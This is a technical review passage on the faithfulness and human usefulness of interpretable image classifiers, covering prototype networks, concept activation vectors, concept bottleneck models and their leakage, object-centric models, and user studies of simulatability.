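To test the opposite direction, they used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. They compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent on test photographs compressed in the same way, but fell to between 45 and 50 per cent on the originals. Similarity scores also dropped sharply for patches that looked the same to a person.

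The compression test is more worrying because the network can fail this way without anyone attacking it. The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a sign of the species, much as the altered woodpecker classifier used bark. Its explanation would still show two similar heads, and a user would have no reason to doubt it. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people can easily spot a silly match in a picture of a bird, but may not in a medical scan. If most scans of one disease came from the same hospital, a prototype network might match them by traces of that hospital's equipment.

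Both faults have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the stomach attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but it also cut accuracy from 76 and 80 per cent to 56 and 59 per cent. Compressing random training photographs from every species reduced accuracy much less and left the network about equally accurate on compressed and original photographs, although some similarity scores still changed in ways people wouldn't expect. This second remedy works only if the developers already know which irrelevant trace to look for.

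### Outside the rectangle

ProtoPNet draws its rectangle by stretching the 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores over the photograph and marking the area with the highest scores. But each cell in the grid contains information from well beyond its own patch of the photograph. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this matters.

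For each test photograph, they found the prototype with the highest similarity score, then altered the pixels outside its rectangle to lower that score as much as they could. They left the pixels inside unchanged. If the score depended only on what was inside the rectangle, it wouldn't change. For ProtoPNet it fell by 23.7 per cent on average, which would take the woodpecker's head from 6.5 to about 5.0. The rectangle often moved as well.

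Sacha and colleagues also tried two repairs during training. They passed each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the rectangle hidden, and penalised the network if the similarity scores changed. They also covered random parts of the training photographs. The table gives their results for ProtoPNet and three later prototype networks, and the repaired figures are for the best combination of the two techniques.

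| | ProtoPNet | TesNet | ProtoPool | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in similarity | 23.7% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| Fall in similarity, repaired | 1.7% | 0.1% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 76.4% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on altered photographs | 68.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on altered photographs, repaired | 74.0% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

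The repair nearly removed the problem in ProtoPNet without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it hardly helped ProtoPool. TesNet was fairly reliable from the start, perhaps because it measures similarity differently. These results come from changes designed to do as much damage as possible, so the background probably matters less in everyday use.

A repaired network can still match two patches for the wrong reason. Compression also leaves traces inside the rectangle, so a network could pass this test while matching heads by those traces.

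### What people make of the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They compared both with two methods that produce heatmaps, GradCAM and BagNet. Each of the 19 studies had 50 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

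In the *agreement* task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. These are the results for birds:

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that participants believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
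| Wrong answers that participants believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct choice from four when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Correct choice from four when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

ProtoPNet did best on the agreement task. Participants believed its right answers 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. On the distinction task, they did better with GradCAM, but only when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did little better than chance with either kind of heatmap. Kim and colleagues didn't run the distinction task on the prototype networks' wrong predictions, so the agreement task is their only evidence on whether people can catch a prototype network's mistakes.

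Participants also rated how similar each patch looked to its prototype. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's own scores (0.06). This disagreement, rather than trouble following the tree, probably explains why they did so badly with ProtoTree, since they answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

The evidence of a gap is weaker for ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues report correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative number means agreement, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values imply only about ten data points per correlation, so the −0.52 could well reflect real agreement that the study was too small to confirm.

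*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. It argues that people are unreliable at putting fine-grained numbers on vague ideas such as similarity. It also objects that HIVE hid the network's similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by species, which isn't how many prototype networks work. The objection about the scores is partly fair, because people can't tell a strong match from a weak one without them. But if HIVE had shown the scores, participants in the distinction task could have added them up and chosen the highest total without looking at the birds. Kim and colleagues had also simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one answer has ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, a heatmap, a score and a weight.

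People still liked having explanations. On average, participants said a model without them would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Both figures are larger than the 3.5 points of accuracy lost, at worst, by using prototypes. But even 6.2 points is a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that left people believing half of the network's mistakes.

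### Showing whole examples

A simpler approach is to show people the whole training photographs most similar to the new one. This works with any image network, because a separate program finds the examples after the network has classified the new photograph. But the network doesn't use these examples to classify it, so they aren't faithful by design, even in the limited sense that ProtoPNet's explanations are.

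Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared such examples with heatmaps. They asked 320 non-experts whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. The photographs showed either everyday objects and animals, from a collection called ImageNet, or breeds of dog. Everybody saw the label, the network's confidence in it and three typical photographs of the labelled category. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three photographs in that category that were closest to the new one in the network's activations.

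| Extra information | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people the nearest examples helped them with ImageNet but made them do worse with dogs. The tests were unusually hard because about two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, higher than any group scored with the dogs.

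Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do with ordinary photographs in their usual proportions. In that estimate, people shown the nearest examples scored highest on dogs too, at 82.9 per cent. A computer that accepted every label above a set confidence level scored 81.1 per cent, and people with heatmaps or no extra information scored below that. So the harm came from the tampered photographs, where the examples often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the dog in the picture.

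This suggests that examples help if people can see the difference that matters. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeet examples all had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a person who had never heard of either bird could reject the label. But the examples don't supply the knowledge needed to tell apart two similar breeds.

The result doesn't show that people understood the network better. They could have rejected "lorikeet" just by learning what lorikeets look like. People in the nearest-example group also saw six photographs of the category while everybody else saw three, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra pictures. A group that saw six typical photographs would have shown whether it did. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.7 per cent and five who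 saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0 per cent.

### Highlighting the part that matches

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) combines explanations by similar parts and past cases. Its method, which works with any image network, finds a training photograph similar to the input, then draws a box around the part of each picture that mattered most.

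They tested whether the boxed parts of the training photographs mattered by covering them and training the network further. With one version of the method, covering the boxed parts of bird photographs reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when they covered random parts. For ImageNet, the figures were 66 and 68 per cent. The boxed parts were therefore important to what the network learned about birds but had little effect for ImageNet.

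Kenny and colleagues then showed 163 people 24 photographs that the network had labelled wrongly, each with one similar training photograph. Half of the pairs had boxes and half didn't. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. Boxes changed the ratings only for a few ambiguous photographs in one of the two sets, raising the average from 2.83 to 3.04. The researchers picked out these photographs after seeing the results, and the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = .036).

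They interpret the effect as an improvement in people's judgement. One of the ambiguous photographs showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". A box around the lemon explains the mistake, and people could reasonably think the label less wrong after seeing it. But all of these labels were wrong by the official answers, so the boxes also made people more accepting of errors. The study can't distinguish between these interpretations because participants never had to predict how the network would label another picture, such as the same pie without the lemons.

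### Clearer prototypes

All of these human studies used image networks that are now old, and later prototype networks are designed to make the matches easier to interpret. With ProtoPNet, people can't tell from a pair of patches which shared property counted. Two blue wings might match because of their colour, their shape or their feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype after training. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, change the network so that several patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the shade is probably what matters. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of the original networks.

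Showing more patches also exposes prototypes that mix unrelated things. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to correct these. It starts from PIP-Net, a 2023 prototype network that illustrates each prototype with ten patches. If some patches show heads and others show wings, the user sorts a few of them into two groups. The software then copies the prototype and trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. A separate program looks for prototypes whose patches fall into distinct clusters, so that users don't have to search through hundreds. Michalski and colleagues report that splitting prototypes this way makes them more consistent without making the network less accurate.

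The study also used a newer image network because about 92 per cent of the patches for a typical prototype show the same part of a bird with that network, compared with 63 per cent with an older one.

Letting users revise explanations could lead to the over-fitting to human intuition that Freiesleben and König warn about, though the risk is smaller than with a heatmap because the user's corrections change the network's calculation as well as the pictures. But users correct only what they can see. In their study with real photographs, Michalski and colleagues asked people whether prototypes looked consistent before and after the split. A prototype whose ten patches all show heads would look consistent even if the network matched those heads by traces of compression. Repeating Hoffmann and colleagues' compression test on the revised network would show whether it relies on such traces.

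## Are explanations by named concepts and objects faithful, and can people use them?

When a prototype network shows matching patches, people have to guess which shared property mattered. A named concept such as "red crown" tells them, if the name is right. Researchers either look for named concepts in an already trained network or build a network that has to use them.

### Finding the direction of a concept

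Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users choose the concept. Their method, TCAV, can test whether stripes matter when a network answers "zebra":

1. A user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. In one case, 30 photographs of a concept were enough.
2. The network processes all of them, and a computer records the activations in one layer.
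3. A simple classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, the computer works out whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise.

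The calculation in the fourth step is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where *a* is the list of activations, *v* is the concept activation vector with its length set to 1, and *h*(*a*) is the zebra score that the rest of the network calculates from *a*. The symbol ∇*h*(*a*) stands for how fast that score changes with each activation.

In the woodpecker classifier, these rates are the weights for red and bark, which are (1.5, 0.1) in the original and (0.1, 1.5) in the altered version. If *v* is (1, 0), or pure red, *S* is 1.5 for the original classifier and 0.1 for the altered one. Both are positive for every photograph, so "red crown" gets the highest possible TCAV score in both classifiers, even though red hardly affects the altered one. Kim and colleagues point out that the score leaves out the size of *S*, and that researchers could use a measure that includes it. Researchers would need such a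 measure to tell these two classifiers apart.

The user's choice of photographs can also mislead. Suppose every photograph of a red crown shows a bird on a tree trunk, and the resulting vector is (0.6, 0.8), which represents bark more than red. In a classifier with a weight of 0 for red and 1.5 for bark, *S* would be 1.2, and the user would conclude that red crowns matter when they have no effect. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and reject any concept whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out meaningless directions but wouldn't detect this mistake, because the photographs of red crowns stay the same.

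Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much explanations depend on the choice of photographs. For each of 32 concepts, they calculated two vectors in the same network, one from each of two standard collections of labelled photographs. Most of the vectors detected their own concept well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A simpler method, which fits a weighted sum of concepts to the network's answers, was just as unstable. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other.

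TCAV did well in an experiment where Kim and colleagues roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a one-word caption at the bottom. The caption always matched the picture for one network, while random words replaced some or all of the captions for the others. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it for cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern.

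They also showed heatmaps from these networks to 50 people and asked whether the picture or the caption was more important to the network. People were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that concepts are easier to understand.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades eye damage caused by diabetes. One kind of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, although doctors take it as a sign of a more severe grade. The network also often graded mild cases too severely. A doctor said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less importance for the mild grade, but TCAV, which can reveal such a problem, gives her no way to do so.

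### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give users something they can correct. Their networks work in two steps. Step *g* turns the input *x* into a score for each named concept, and step *f* calculates the answer from those scores alone:

answer = *f*(*g*(*x*))

This invented bottleneck has three concepts and, as before, answers "woodpecker" if the total is above 2. The photograph shows a woodpecker with mud on its crown, and a shadow makes its feet look webbed.

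| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pointed bill | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Webbed feet | −3 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.3 | | 2.1 |

A network that has to base its answer on scores for named concepts might reject "woodpecker" because it wrongly detects webbed feet. A birdwatcher who sees that the feet aren't webbed can change that score to 0, and the answer becomes "woodpecker". The explanation "It would have answered 'woodpecker' if it hadn't detected webbed feet" is therefore certain to be true of this network. It might not be true of an ordinary network, whose answer doesn't have to depend on the concepts.

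Koh and colleagues tried the design on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two steps in three ways. *Independent* training teaches *f* from the correct concept labels. *Sequential* training finishes *g* first and then teaches *f* from its scores. *Joint* training adjusts both steps at once to reduce

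error in the answer + *λ* × total error in the concepts

where *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. These are the results for birds:

| | Species wrong | Attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Koh and colleagues trained probes to read the attributes from the ordinary network's activations. On the X-rays, all three bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis at least as accurately as an ordinary network did. They also report that the bottleneck models' accuracy rises well above an ordinary network's when a simulated expert corrects some of the concept scores.

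### What else a score can carry

The bottleneck ensures that the answer depends only on the concept scores, but those scores can contain information that their names don't suggest. Suppose two species of woodpecker have the same crown, bill and feet. The three concepts can't separate them, but joint training still rewards the network for telling them apart. It could learn to use a difference in their tails to give "red crown" a score of 0.98 for one species and 0.90 for the other. Both scores correctly mean "yes", and *f* can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.94. A user would see a red crown in both explanations and couldn't tell why the answers differ. If the user changed both scores to 1, the network would give both birds the same name.

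Researchers call this *leakage*, and the results for birds suggest that it happens in practice. Joint training, unlike sequential training, lets *g* change to help *f*. It reduced species errors by 4.4 percentage points but attribute errors by only 0.3 points, or about one attribute in every three birds. Such a small improvement in the attributes seems unlikely to explain the whole gain in species accuracy, and the rest probably came from extra information in the scores. This isn't proof, because the few attributes that joint training corrected may have been unusually informative.

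The risk depends on *λ*, which sets how much an error in one attribute counts. Koh and colleagues set it to 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds, so each attribute error for birds counted a hundredth as much as it would have with *λ* at 1. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used the same two values in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), and acknowledge that their results depend heavily on them.

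The bird labels make another error possible. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even in photographs where the wings are hidden. A network could therefore predict these labels well by recognising a crow from its shape and inferring the colour of its wings. An explanation that the network answered "crow" because it detected black wings would then have the order backwards.

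This is plausible because species may be easier for networks to learn than attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured precision, adjusted for how common each category is, and found a median of 65.9 per cent for the bird species and 2.3 per cent for the attributes. The comparison favours the species, though, because the researchers trained only a simple linear model to detect the attributes, using features from a network built for other images. The X-ray labels don't have this particular fault, because each one describes an individual knee.

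There are several ways to reduce leakage, and each has a cost or a gap:

- Independent training never lets *f* learn from the scores, so *f* can't learn what a hidden signal in them means. On birds, it made about four percentage points more errors than joint training.
- Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" removes differences such as 0.98 and 0.90. But a jointly trained network could still leak by giving a deliberately wrong "yes". Comparing accuracy before and after rounding would also help to measure the leakage.
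- Adding the missing concepts, such as the tail, gives the network less reason to leak. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) cites later work that expands the set of concepts, but longer explanations are harder for people to use.

Some recent networks instead let more information through. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that finds its own concepts, which people name afterwards from example photographs. For each photograph, every concept has a yes-or-no score and a list of 128 numbers, and a small additional network turns the list into the concept's weight. With 30 concepts, the model correctly classified 57.8 per cent of photographs in a test with 200 categories, compared with 57.6 per cent for an ordinary network and 39.6 per cent for a prototype network.

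These are impressive results for a network that explains its answers by a weighted sum. But the 128 numbers can encode almost anything about the whole photograph, while the user sees only the concept and its weight. If "tree trunk" counts strongly towards one species and weakly towards another, the explanation shows both weights correctly but not why they differ. The design therefore deliberately allows leakage. De Santis and colleagues see the richer information as an advantage, and it does help accuracy.

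### From whole photographs to objects

Most concept bottlenecks give one set of scores to the whole photograph. If the scores for "dog", "car" and "black" are all high, the user can't tell whether the dog or the car is black, and the scores don't show whether there are two dogs. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* presents a network that looks for objects first:

1. An object detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a certainty score. The network discards boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain, and those that overlap heavily with a more certain box. It keeps a fixed maximum number of the rest.
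2. A program based on CLIP describes the whole photograph and each boxed object with a few words from a large vocabulary, giving each word a strength.
3. The network combines these descriptions into one list, and a weighted sum of the list gives the answer.

Suppose the strength of "pelican" is 0.8 for the whole photograph and 0.9 and 0.7 for two boxed birds. The network can keep the maximum (0.9), add the strengths (2.4) or count how often the word appears (3). Unlike the maximum, the sum and the count can help distinguish two pelicans from one.

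To test the method, the researchers created COCOLogic, a collection of photographs with ten labels defined by logical rules. For example, "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird, and "Leash vs Licence" requires a dog or a car but not both.

| | Accuracy on COCOLogic |
|---|---|
| Concepts for the whole photograph | 58.8% |
| The same, with as many active concepts as the object-based network | 60.0% |
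| Objects found by SAM, a general-purpose program | 62.4% |
| Objects found by Mask R-CNN | 68.8% |

Looking for objects helped, and the second row shows that this wasn't just because the network had more concepts. But much of the gain depended on the detector. Mask R-CNN had already learned to find the object categories that define the labels, and with SAM the advantage over the second row was only 2.4 percentage points.

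The photographs are also spread very unevenly across the labels. Five labels cover almost 98 per cent of them, while "Pair of Pets" has 56 out of about 24,500. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance on the rules that require counting objects.

An explanation from this network is faithful to its weighted sum, but that sum may not match the rule behind the label. If "dog" and "car" both count towards "Leash vs Licence", a user will expect a photograph with both to score higher. It does, although the rule excludes such photographs. The explanation would therefore help the user notice a possible mistake.

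Combining the descriptions also removes the information about which object each concept came from. The network can keep the descriptions separate, but with three objects this reduced accuracy on COCOLogic from 68.8 to 66.3 per cent. The concept names may also be wrong, because the program often describes small objects poorly. Debole and colleagues, whom the researchers cite, found that bottlenecks with concepts from models like CLIP can classify well even when those concepts match experts' labels badly. The researchers didn't test whether people understand their network's explanations.

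### Agents that choose objects

*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) presents OCEAN, a system that labels a picture and shows the objects behind the label. It first divides the picture into *slots*, lists of numbers that each stand for roughly one object. Two small networks, called agents, then take turns picking a slot and proposing a label. In the main version, they stop when they propose the same label with more than 70 per cent confidence. The explanation consists of the objects they picked, usually about three.

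Each agent has two memories. One takes in all the slots and decides which to pick, and the other takes in only the chosen slots and decides the label. This is meant to make the label depend only on objects the user can see, but the choice of slots could leak information about hidden objects. For example, an agent could learn to pick a cube or a sphere first depending on an object it never shows, and then choose the label based on which came first. Training rewards correct labels, so it wouldn't discourage this.

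The slots also mix colour, size and shape, so knowing that a sphere mattered doesn't tell you whether its colour did. Teoh and colleagues think this mixing partly explains why OCEAN confuses objects of the same shape. They tested OCEAN on artificial pictures of simple shapes. In the CLEVR-Hans collections, the training pictures contain misleading coincidences between properties, but the "fair" test pictures don't.

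| Test pictures | OCEAN | Ordinary image network | Ordinary classifier using slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 labels | 77.6% | 90.3% | 86.7% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 labels, fair | 70.2% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 labels | 78.5% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 labels, fair | 52.6% | 60.9% | 85.6% |
| Multi-dSprites | 79.8% | 83.2% | 92.7% |

OCEAN is less accurate than both alternatives in every row, so Teoh and colleagues are generous in calling its accuracy competitive. In the fair test with three labels, it scores 33 percentage points below a classifier that uses the same kind of slots. The slots therefore can't be the only cause of its low accuracy, and choosing only a few of them probably lowers accuracy considerably.

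Teoh and colleagues showed participants an explanation and asked them to guess which label the network had given. Participants also rated six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the quality of the explanation", from 1 to 5.

| | Labels guessed, Multi-dSprites | Labels guessed, CLEVR-Hans | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 73% | 96% | 3.8 |
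| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM with slots | 85% | 81% | 3.2 |

OCEAN came first on both measures, but Teoh and colleagues don't report how many people took part. The test was also too easy to distinguish the best methods on CLEVR-Hans, where participants guessed perfectly with three of them. Someone who knows that a label requires three spheres and sees three spheres in the explanation can guess the label without knowing how the network works. A harder test would use pictures that the network gets wrong, or have people predict what would happen if one sphere changed colour.

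### How many concepts people can handle

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model for birds uses 112 attributes, and some methods use more than a thousand. To find out how many concepts people can cope with, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs and had to work out which of four labels, such as "bedroom", a network had given each one. Some saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those present in the photograph. A computer then added up each label's weights for the ticked concepts and showed the totals. Others saw ten example photographs for each label instead of concepts.

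| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's label identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

As the list of concepts grew, people missed more of them and took much longer, but their accuracy at identifying the label hardly changed. The small advantage over examples could easily be due to chance.

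For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the second row from participants' ticks, taking whichever label had the highest total, so it doesn't measure people's own predictions. They had also selected photographs for which correct ticks would always give the network's label, so every error came from a wrong or missing tick. Even with eight concepts, people's ticks gave the wrong label about 35 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people have trouble finding the concepts in a photograph, but not whether they understood how the concepts led to the answer, since the computer worked out the label from their ticks.

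Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, partly because of participants' preferences. When people chose between shorter and more accurate explanations, 82 per cent picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent picked 64. The advice is sensible, but 32 isn't a sharp limit. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, and the photograph task never used more than 32.

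A short list isn't always clear either. One explanation for "bedroom" in the paper has 37 concepts, and its three largest weights are 4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and 1.3 for sky. Most people would expect the bed, but they may struggle to guess why sky counts towards a bedroom.

### Recognising a concept and knowing what it does

De Santis and colleagues tested whether people could understand the concepts their network had found on its own. They gave 72 people 18 questions of three types. Participants picked the one photograph out of five that didn't belong to a concept, chose a photograph to complete a set of four, or named a concept in one or two words. Half the questions used concepts from their network, and half used concepts from an older network called BotCL.

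People did better with the new network's concepts than with those of BotCL, the only network used for comparison. The largest gains in accuracy were 25 per cent at spotting intruders and 64 per cent at completing sets. People also chose more similar names for the same concept.

People can also spot an intruder without knowing what the concept is. In one of the study's examples, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thinks the concept is "animals other than birds" and someone who thinks it is "animals with pale coats" will both choose the right photograph, but they would disagree about whether a black dog fits the concept. Asking people to name the concept is a better check because it would expose this disagreement.

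None of the 18 questions asked how the network uses a concept, which matters in one of De Santis and colleagues' explanations, for a photograph of a turtle. The active concepts include reptiles, water animals and, by mistake, trucks. Someone who had looked at the example photographs could easily name all three. But the truck concept counted *against* "turtle", and someone who knew only its name might assume that the network mistook the turtle's shell for a truck and called the animal a turtle for that reason.

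## Can people predict a model better after reading an explanation of it?

The surest way to expose a misunderstanding like the one about the turtle is to ask people what the network will answer next, but researchers seldom test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

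The true figure is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that used a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Their list left out "user study", a common name for this kind of research. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. But they point out that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7 per cent. Many of the studies they found simply asked participants whether a method seemed explainable, or had them compare it with something obviously worse.

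### How to measure simulatability

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's output on new or changed inputs. In *forward simulation*, people study some examples and then predict the model's answers for inputs they haven't seen. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's answer, and predict what the answer will be after a change to the input, such as painting out the woodpecker's red crown. Either way, researchers measure

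gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

It is easy to get a large gain that means nothing. Suppose three groups of people predict the woodpecker classifier's answers for the same 20 photographs, with these invented results:

| | Correct predictions out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 12 |
| Explanations of these 20 photographs | 19 |
| Explanations of other photographs, studied beforehand | 13 |

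The second group did well because an explanation such as "the red crown counted towards woodpecker" reveals the answer. A note with only the word "woodpecker" would have raised its scores even more without teaching anyone about the classifier. Only the third group had to apply what it had learned to new photographs, so the real gain is 5 percentage points, not 35. Explanations that revealed the answer may also account for some of the perfect scores in Teoh and colleagues' study of OCEAN.

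Knowledge of the subject can also inflate the scores. If the classifier is right about 18 of the 20 photographs, a birdwatcher can score 90 per cent by naming each bird correctly, without understanding the classifier at all. Careful researchers therefore choose inputs so that the model gets about half of them wrong.

### Five methods compared

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took both precautions. They tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. Some students predicted whether a network would call a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network would put a person's income above $50,000, based on a table of facts about that person. They made each prediction once without explanations and again after seeing explanations of one of five kinds:

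- *LIME* listed the words or facts that counted most, with a weight for each.
- *Anchor* gave a rule under which the network's answer would almost always stay the same.
- *Prototype* showed the most similar stored example, taken from a prototype network.
- *Decision boundary* showed a series of small edits that ended in a different answer.
- *Composite* combined the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns split the predictions one way, and the last two split the same predictions another way.

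| | Reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME for incomes (p = .014) and prototypes for altered inputs (p = .032). Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, even if no explanation helped. But the study was too small to rule out useful gains, since most estimates could be off by about 10 points in either direction. The students always predicted without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

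Prototype explanations, which show similar past cases, seemed to help students when they could look at the cases next to the input, but not when they had to remember them and apply them to new inputs. Hase and Bansal report that some students found it hard to retain what they had learned, so the forward test partly measured memory.

To predict how changing an input will affect a model's answer, people need to know what the answer depends on, and an explanation that only lists what was enough for the answer doesn't tell them. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network rated a review positive that called a film "bittersweet". When they replaced three words, including "bittersweet", the network changed its answer to negative. Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive, which doesn't help once the word is gone. LIME gave the three words such small weights that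 nobody would have expected replacing them to matter. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

### A model simple enough to read

Rudin's alternative is to use models so simple that they need no separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants that tested whether people understand such models. The model estimated the prices of New York flats with a weighted sum. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see the weights and others couldn't. For most of the flats in the test, every version gave the same price after rounding, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

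Participants guessed what price the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two weights guessed best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned to compare these last two groups, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with new participants. Eight weights were apparently already too many for people to use, even though they explained the model completely and faithfully.

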